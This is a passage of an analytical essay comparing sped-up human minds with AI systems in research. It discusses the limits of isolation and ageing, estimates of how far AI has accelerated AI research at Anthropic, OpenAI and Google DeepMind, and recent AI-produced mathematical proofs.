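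Isolation can do harm much sooner. In the 1950s, researchers at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room wearing goggles that let in only blurred light, with their hands covered and a constant hum in their ears. Most quit within two or three days, and many hallucinated. Company and work make a great difference. From 2010 to 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. One reported symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two showed no noticeable problems. Albert Woodfox spent more than 40 years in solitary confinement in Louisiana and afterwards wrote an acclaimed memoir.

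Woodfox's 40 years in isolation show that some people can endure it for decades, but a mind running at 1,000× would live through 40 years in about two weeks of ordinary time. Woodfox also had books, letters and other prisoners within earshot. A fast mind would need the equivalent, which probably means companions who run at the same speed, since a friend at ordinary speed would seem to take days to answer a simple question. Choosing an unusually resilient person to copy would also help.

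Even a contented mind might become set in its ways. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about emulations, Hanson argues that minds grow less flexible with subjective age. He compares them to large computer programs, which become harder to change as people add to them. An emulation's simulated neurons needn't decay, but that won't prevent rigidity if it comes from experience itself.

It isn't clear how much of ordinary mental ageing comes from experience. Scores on tests of quick reasoning fall from early adulthood, but damage to ageing tissue could explain much of that decline, and vocabulary keeps growing into people's sixties. David Hull and two colleagues found in 1978 that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how readily British scientists had accepted Darwin's theory of evolution. That suggests people become only modestly more rigid within a normal lifetime, but it is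 little evidence about someone aged 500.

Experiments on artificial neural networks offer some support for Hanson. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-sorting tasks, one after another. With standard methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, although nothing in them had worn out. The researchers largely prevented this by continually resetting a small number of the least-used units. Brains learn differently, and nobody knows which parts of an emulated brain would be safe to reset.

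### Starting again from a rested copy

A cruder remedy is to reset the whole mind, by saving an emulation after a good holiday and starting a new copy from that file whenever the current one becomes tired, bored or stale. Hanson expects emulations to make many copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire. Each copy would start fresh, so endurance would no longer limit the total work one person's copies could do.

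The new copy would lack everything its predecessor had learned since the save, except what the predecessor wrote down. Suppose each copy works for a subjective year, and reading about a year of earlier work takes 1 per cent of a year. The second copy would spend less than four days reading. The fifty-first would spend half its year reading, and the hundred-and-first would do nothing else. At 1,000×, the hundred-and-first copy would start after about five weeks. Good summaries would postpone the problem but leave out the hunches and practised skills that people can't easily put into words. The copy would also be just as biased as the original, and would repeat any mistake its predecessors hadn't noted.

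Saving a new copy of the mind after each productive period would preserve more of what it had learned. A physicist could study for a subjective decade, take a long rest and then be saved as the new starting point. That would deal with exhaustion, but if learning itself makes minds rigid, each copy would be a little more rigid than the last. Operators could keep copies of different ages, since the younger ones might be more flexible and the older ones would know more.

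Cognitive closure, if people are subject to it, would survive all of these remedies. The other limits vary in what relieves them.

| Limit | Effect of more subjective time | Effect of tools, training or copies | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reading, writing and speech | Cured by outside clocks | Little needed | Many subjective years to read a large library |
| One train of thought | Mostly cured | Copies can each follow one | Comparing the results |
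| Small working memory | Practice builds larger groups | Notes and software help, but software lags behind a fast mind | Unfamiliar ideas with many parts that depend on one another |
| Hasty mistakes | Mostly cured | Checklists help | Errors the person doesn't notice |
| Anchoring | May shrink | Training reduces it | Some anchoring |
| Misreading a problem | Little effect alone | Training, rewording and discussion help | Biases nobody has identified |
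| Defending favoured beliefs | Disputed | Critics with different views help more than identical copies | Convictions that all the copies share |
| Poor judgement where feedback is slow | Little effect | Past cases give some practice | Waiting for new results |
| Tiredness | Sleep takes seconds | A rested copy can take over | Very little |
| Isolation | Gets worse | Companions at the same speed help | Unknown effects after the first century |
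| Rigidity with age | Probably gets worse | A reset restores flexibility | Loss of what the mind had learned |

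## How much does faster thinking speed up research?

A mind that had escaped most human limits would still need results it couldn't get by thinking alone. AI research is probably the best field for measuring how much that would slow it down. AI companies can count the chips their experiments use, and they track how quickly their models improve. AI also now does much of the researchers' work, which provides some evidence of what happens when thinking becomes faster and cheaper.

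### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies. Each has the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100s (a common AI chip) running for a year. The companies differ in their staff and in how much time the staff have.

| Company | Time | Researchers | Quality of researchers | Chips per researcher |
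|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | None better than today's median | 650,000 |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | As at a leading AI company | 2,500 |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All as good as today's best | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times faster than people. Only part of that speedup comes from faster thinking. A factor of three comes from working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from better coordination.

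Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that SlowCorp would make at most a tenth as much progress on AI methods as NormalCorp. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring a similar gain. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make about 20 times as much progress as NormalCorp. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster than NormalCorp has to either explain why SlowCorp would be so much slower or deny that it would be.

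The two steps might not match, for several reasons. Extra staff get in one another's way, so Greenblatt cuts NormalCorp's staff by only four fifths to make SlowCorp but multiplies it by 50 to make AutomatedCorp. A week may also be too short for people to get started on anything, so he suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks if that seems fairer. Finally, SlowCorp loses its few brilliant researchers, who may matter most, while AutomatedCorp only gains more people like them.

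A more serious objection is that companies already balance what they spend on staff and chips. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat. A farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water, but wouldn't grow much more with 100 times as much. He doubts that AI research is like this, because researchers' computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and both staff and chips still matter.

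He also imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than us and whose best researchers are only as good as our median researcher. To them, our AI companies would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. They would be wrong to decide that faster researchers wouldn't help. We have no special reason to think the benefits of speed stop at human speed.

This is a good reply to someone who has only a vague feeling that returns must diminish about now, but we can estimate how much computing power each researcher would have. AutomatedCorp's researchers would have one chip each, while today's researchers might have thousands. Greenblatt assumes that better methods would by then have reduced the computing power that experiments need, so that training a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, would take 15,000 chip-hours. After setting aside the fifth of the chips that run the researchers,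 each researcher could train one such model about every two years of their own time. That is enough for a lot of research on small models, but perhaps not on the largest ones.

### Labour and computing power

Economists treat research as something a company produces from labour and computing power, and use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per worker, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are called substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Drivers and lorries are complements, because hiring more drivers soon stops helping unless the company also buys lorries.

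If labour *L* and computing power *K* count equally and the elasticity is *σ*, a standard formula for output is

(½*K*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

With an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*). One unit of each input produces one unit of research. Ten units of labour with the same computing power produce 20/11, or about 1.8, and a thousand produce just under 2. Even unlimited labour can't produce more than 2. Amdahl's law gives the same result for a task that is half thinking.

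| Elasticity | Output with 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 2.9× | 17× | 88× | 512× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | 250,000× | No limit |

The benefit of faster thinking depends heavily on whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 0.9. Robert Chirinko, who surveyed estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy in 2008, favoured 0.4 to 0.6. By this formula, that range would make AutomatedCorp only about 1.6 to 2.8 times as productive as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's symmetry would also fail at an elasticity of 0.5. With the inputs weighted equally, cutting labour 250-fold would slow research about 125-fold, while raising labour 2,500-fold would only double the speed of research.

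But AI research may differ from the rest of the economy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. One estimate was 2.58, which would make thinking a very good substitute for computing power. The other was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

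The difference comes from what counts as an experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and companies bought far more of it per worker, which suggests that computing power and labor are substitutes. But the biggest models also grew. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the biggest, the price of each test rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on tests, which suggests that they couldn't replace them with more thinking.

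Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and had to guess many of the wages. They also had no figures for how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. This assumption means a company could run the same number of large experiments every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

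The speedup depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat the required fraction as fixed, but a fast mind might use its extra time to find better small tests, which would make experiments less of a bottleneck.

Some improvements only show up at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Researchers who thought faster but had no more chips would get only the smaller gain. Thinking alone may therefore achieve less than past progress suggests, because companies were also buying more chips during that time.

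Davidson thinks the exaggeration is modest, since companies probably compare each new model with one from only a few months or a year earlier. In another of his invented examples, a company trains a new model with three times as much computing power as last year's and calculates that its new methods are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. It would have found 2.5 times if it had tested the new methods at last year's scale. He asks companies to publish the figure measured at the earlier scale.

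A different ceiling applies when machines can do only some of the thinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that if machines can do a share *a* of research tasks and have unlimited computing power, research can go at most 1/(1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)) times as fast as people could manage alone, where *σ* is now the elasticity between tasks and is below 1. If *σ* is 0.5, machines that can do half of the tasks make research up to 4 times as fast, and machines that can do 90 per cent make it up to 100 times as fast, because people can spend all their time on the remaining tasks. An emulated researcher could do all of the thinking, so only the experiments would hold it back.

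### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considered the case where coding used to take half of their time. If extra code had been useless until the rest of their work caught up, even instant coding would only have doubled the amount they wrote. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that they found other uses for the extra code, and Kwa estimates that each researcher got about 2.5 times as much done.

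Some of the code may be long-winded, or written for tools that nobody needed. Other evidence suggests that gains in speed overstate gains in usefulness. In a METR survey (2026), workers' median estimate was that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Even these estimates may be too high, because in an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

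The most thorough investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

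The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure.

Still, the result surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

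Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues that researchers must have sped up much more than the models did. Part of the improvement in models comes from bigger training runs, whose growth hadn't accelerated, so progress in methods must have become two to three times faster. That progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, labour must have increased by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

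If that is right, making researchers ten times as productive only doubled the pace of progress. But Cotra's figure assumes an elasticity of 1, so it can't be used as evidence that the elasticity is 1. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, which is consistent with the tenfold figure, though METR's experiment with programmers is a reason to distrust such reports.

Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strictest bottleneck views, because progress sped up when labour did, even though computing power didn't. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. His conclusion seems right if the true figure is 2, but if it is 1.4, an elasticity of 0.5 could still be correct.

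The answer also depends on how much computing power Anthropic's experiments used. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiments need computing power too. A company whose researchers suddenly have far more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

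Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI quadruples the researchers' labour, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast with the same chips and four times as fast with four times as many chips. On this accounting, 55 per cent of the combined gain comes from AI and 45 per cent from the chips. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by that 55 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI. But Tadepalli infers the increase in chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from a record of the chips it used.

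Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This supports METR's view that bigger training runs don't explain the acceleration. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which would make little sense if good ideas could easily replace it.

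But the acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody attributes that speedup to AI doing research, because the coding agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning training, only later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

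This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's. METR may have good reasons to reject it as the main cause of the current pace, but the redactions hide them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss. A language model first learns to predict text, and its loss is lower when it predicts unseen text more accurately. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

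That doesn't mean OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. Kaplan points out that loss leaves out the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Broader indices of what OpenAI's models can do show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

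There is also an ordinary explanation for the sudden fall. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it couldn't use before. Progress would then look very fast for a while even if nobody was thinking any faster. A few more models should help settle this, because progress would slow once the backlog was used up, unless the research process itself had become faster.

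Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

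That last figure may explain why Google gained so little. An AI that writes code in a minute and then waits an hour for someone to look at it isn't much faster than that person. If Anthropic's models needed help less often, they could have sped up research more without thinking any faster.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was more positive, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements can be true, because AI could have been a major factor in some gains without changing the overall rate of improvement. But the October report is better evidence, because it relied on a measured index, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in an interview.

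### Faster researchers or more of them

These companies ran many AI agents at once rather than making a human mind run faster. The agents were faster than people at some tasks and worse at others. Cotra's tenfold gain is an estimate of how much faster the human researchers would have to be to get the same results without AI. Cotra compares it to putting each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched the gain by hiring more people, however many.

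Greenblatt's figures allow a rough comparison between adding staff and making them faster. He assumes that, because of crowding, multiplying a company's staff by *n* multiplies its effective labour by only *n*^0.7 when the company is fairly small and *n*^0.3 when it is very large. Making everyone *n* times faster multiplies effective labour by the full *n*. His formula for labour and computing power then gives these results.

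| Change | Effective labour | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many staff, severe crowding | 2× | 1.5× |
| Ten times as many staff, mild crowding | 5× | 2.4× |
| Ten times as much computing power | 1× | 2.8× |
| Staff who work ten times faster | 10× | 3.5× |
| Faster staff and more computing power | 10× | 10× |

On these assumptions, making researchers think faster speeds up progress more than increasing their number by the same factor, but a company gets the full benefit only if its computing power grows too. In AutomatedCorp, the 50-fold speed-up would make progress about 8.6 times as fast, and also having 50 times as many researchers would nearly double that, to about 16 times. This is close to Greenblatt's guess of 20, which also allows for better researchers.

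A thousand-fold speed-up would make progress about 45 times as fast, and a million-fold speed-up about 2,000 times. These figures go far beyond anything anyone has measured. They also assume the elasticity is exactly 1. If it were 0.9 and the two inputs counted equally, progress would be 17 and 88 times as fast, respectively.

Even with a 17-fold speed-up, the company would make about 17 years of progress on AI methods in one year if ideas didn't become harder to find. Greenblatt expects ideas to become harder to find, but thinks a company with a 20-fold speed-up would probably still make at least three ordinary years of overall AI progress in one.

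### Research without experiments

Mathematicians can avoid most of this waiting. AI has recently proved many new theorems, but its work is easiest to compare with human effort in formalisation, which means rewriting a known proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2). Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. A human project led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began in 2024 with five years of funding, and its first goal was only to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s.

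The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer, at about 15,000 pages. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by its staff produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

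Georges Gonthier and 14 colleagues had finished formalising one important part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, in 2012. The original proof was 255 pages long, and formalising it took them six years. The agents dealt with about 60 times as many pages in about a ninetieth of the time. The comparison is unfair to Gonthier's team, who had to build much of the basic algebra themselves, but a better starting point can't explain all of such a large difference.

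Formalisation is also unusually easy to divide among agents. The published proof already contains the intermediate results, so one agent can work on a late chapter while another is still checking an early one. The checker verifies each step, so the agents needn't trust one another or wait for a person's opinion. Discovering a proof is harder to divide, because nobody knows in advance which intermediate results it will need. The two projects are good evidence that intellectual work can go very quickly when it needs no experiments, but they don't show how much of the pace came from the agents' speed and how much from their number.

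One person thinking at 1,000× speed could have managed something similar. If all 15 members of Gonthier's team had worked full time for six years, they would have done 90 years of work, which the fast person could do in about 33 days. But the proof checker would still run at the speed of an ordinary computer, so a ten-second check would feel like nearly three hours to that person.

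## Is there useful intelligence above the human range?

Formalising a proof takes more patience than insight, because somebody has already found the argument. Problems that people had worked on for years without success are a better test of whether any existing system thinks better than people, not just faster. The first examples came from games.

### Judgement in place of search

In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. In the full results, published a year later, it won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000. AlphaZero came out ahead even with a tenth of Stockfish's time.

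AlphaZero could beat Stockfish while searching a thousandth as many positions because it was much better at picking out the moves that deserved attention. But it passed each position through a large neural network, on special chips that did far more arithmetic per second than Stockfish's processors, so it wasn't doing less computation overall.

A later DeepMind network played chess without any search. Anian Ruoss and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had trained it on ten million games, labelled with Stockfish's score for each legal move. During a game it scored every legal move once and played the one with the highest score, without considering the replies. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, but only about 2,300 against other programs.

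An ordinary player with a thousand times as long to think would have to search to work out what this network recognises without searching. But the network learned its judgement from a program that searches, and AlphaZero learned its own from 44 million practice games in nine hours. A person playing one game an hour without a break would need 5,000 years to play that many, or five calendar years at 1,000 times normal speed. Practising faster can therefore improve later judgement, at least in a game where every attempt ends in a clear result.

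### What people learned from the programs

Go players suddenly had a chance to learn from a stronger mind in March 2016, when AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game baffled the commentators. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of the moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, who studied about 750,000 professional moves, found the largest gains early in the game. Players can memorise openings, so some of the improvement may be copying.

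Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people AlphaZero's ideas. They searched its internal activity for patterns linked to choosing one line of play over another. They kept only patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried chess positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions, but with so few people and no comparison group, practice could explain some of the gain.

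These results suggest that people can learn at least some of a much better player's concepts. People had played Go for more than two thousand years without finding ideas that professionals picked up within a few years of seeing them. Finding the ideas was much harder than learning them, and a sped-up human would have to find them alone. At 1,000× speed, a professional would live through those 66 flat years in 24 days and might still play the same openings afterward.

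But both kinds of evidence are biased toward ideas that people can learn. Schut and colleagues discarded patterns that they couldn't teach to another network, and Go players copy the moves they can use. No professional has caught up with the best programs. That could be because people can't learn some of the programs' concepts, or just because people can't calculate as far ahead.

A mind far above the human range at a task can still make mistakes that a person can foresee. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, mostly by getting it to overlook a threat to a large ring of stones. A strong amateur on the team learned the tactic and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. Giving KataGo much more time to search reduced its losses but didn't end them.

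### A third of the famous problems

Mathematics has as strict a test of success as chess, but no upper limit on difficulty. As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* described the results of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program, as ones an expert might have reached with enough time.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

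Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. If the AIs worked mainly by searching through many candidates, we might expect them to do best at finding counterexamples, since a program can try one candidate after another until something breaks the rule.

Many of the results came from OpenAI, which on 6 October released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it at least partly solved roughly one in eleven. Each result took about as much computation as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, perhaps $100 to $1,000 worth. Nobody could find proofs that cheaply by trying every possible string of symbols, so the model must have been good at guessing what to try.

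Search and new ideas can also be parts of the same process. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) reports that many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model settled a question about the limits of quantum computers. Between them, the instances looked for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another, much as a human research group does. It would be hard to say how much of such a proof came from insight and how much from persistence.

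### The Unique Games Conjecture

The best candidate for a really new idea is in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each clue links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Some of these puzzles have a solution that fits 99 per cent of the clues, while others have none that fits more than 1 per cent. Roughly, the conjecture is that no fast method can reliably tell these two kinds of puzzle apart.

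Proofs in this field often use codes, which represent a value with so much repetition that a checker can catch a false entry by reading a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, said that this proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her calling the code "alien craziness", unlike either of the two codes that specialists would have expected.

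Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, also classes the central device as new, meaning that a literature search found no precedent. Xie used an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, to make these judgements and calls them provisional. The device is built so that a theorem people had already proved applies to it unchanged. Even the most original of these proofs therefore depends on earlier human work, as most human proofs do.

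The code may look alien, but people might still have reached it with more time. Moshkovitz still suspects that a proof exists with a more natural code. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof, so human progress hadn't stopped. In January 2026, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years. If he was right, a community of specialists running at 1,000 times normal speed could have found one within about a week.

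People are still working through the proof. Moshkovitz found it impossible to read without AI help, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra assemble clear statements of some of its main claims from all over the paper. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. But eight weeks after the release, specialists hadn't fully absorbed the proof. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still listed the conjecture as an assumption.

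### Old ideas in new combinations

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of the zeta function that control how the prime numbers are spread out all lie on a single line. OpenAI's October release included a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out any of these zeros beyond a certain distance from the line.

The AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that even this result would, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The number theorist Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he had helped develop. He and other experts had worked through it within two weeks.

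Many of the October proofs seem to be like this. Xie examined 38 of the 372 problems, chosen for their prominence, and often found an established method applied in a new setting. In one case, a 1983 theorem about a certain kind of map helped settle a question in a distant part of algebra. Xie found new devices but no new foundational theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that a favourite trick of his appeared in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

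A fast human might do well at this sort of work. Suppose the mathematical literature consists of four million papers of 20 pages each, and a person reads a page in ten minutes. Reading all of it without sleep would take about 1,500 years, or a year and a half at 1,000× speed. But the reader would forget most of it, and would still have to notice which of millions of old ideas belonged together. A language model has already read much of the literature and can recall a great deal of it at once. This may be the clearest way in which its thinking is wider than a person's, and it doesn't require any concepts that people lack.

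### Seventeen million lines

In August 2026 Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it improved a bound on how many of the zeros lie on the critical line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says that Claude drew on decades of human work for this result. On 20 November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis. According to Alpöge, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

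He released the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, probably more than people had ever written in that language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day, using several proof checkers. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

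The proof's length suggests tireless work. Someone who wrote 100 lines of such code every working day would need about 680 years to write 17 million, or around eight months at 1,000 times the speed. But we can't tell from the length how many new ideas the proof contains, because a few brilliant steps could be hidden among a huge amount of routine checking. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

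A reader sped up 1,000× would have much less trouble with the length. At an hour a page, reading all 250,000 pages without rest would take about ten days. That reader could check every step and still not see why the theorem holds, if seeing why means holding the main argument in mind at once. Someone would first have to find a shorter version. There may be none that fits in a human head, and two weeks of searching is far too little to tell.

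### A short proof that people had missed

The invariant subspace problem ended very differently. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. The problem is whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space, other than the single point at zero, into itself. John von Neumann proved a special case in the 1930s.

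On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper giving a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an internal Claude model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it and improved the presentation. Three proof checkers accepted the formal version.

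This is the best evidence of the year for useful intelligence above the human range. Generations of able people had looked for an answer that turned out to be short enough to read in an afternoon. The model must have picked more promising approaches than they did, or tried far more of them. We can't tell which from the paper, because it leaves out the failed attempts. The model may also have benefited from earlier work, since Xie describes an October proof from OpenAI that settled an easier version of the problem, also by building an operator out of simple shifts.

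In any case, people understood the idea as soon as they saw it, as Go players had understood many of AlphaGo's moves. If the hardest problems usually have answers like this one, a fast human could understand a superior mind's discoveries but not make them.

### Catching up with the machines

People can sometimes close the gap quickly once they know that a statement is true. The Komlós conjecture, from the early 1980s, is about a list of arrows, each at most one unit long, in a space with any number of dimensions. The conjecture is that you can always choose which arrows to reverse so that every coordinate of their sum stays within a fixed limit, which is the same however many arrows and dimensions there are.

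In 2026, an AI system proved the Komlós conjecture using advanced techniques. An elementary proof followed within thirty days. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) has since explained the elementary proof for human readers, going through it three times in increasing detail. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his colleagues to put more effort into this work of giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

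Some critics doubt that the machines' results count for much until people have understood them. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticised and used it, and that people don't have enough attention to do this for hundreds of unreadable papers. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, similarly hold that a proof must give people understanding.

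That may be a good account of what mathematics is for, but it isn't evidence about how capable the machines are. A mind could use a true theorem even if no one else understood it. The critics have a stronger case about usefulness to people. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected mathematicians who understood the ideas to find some.

### The mystery of the seeds

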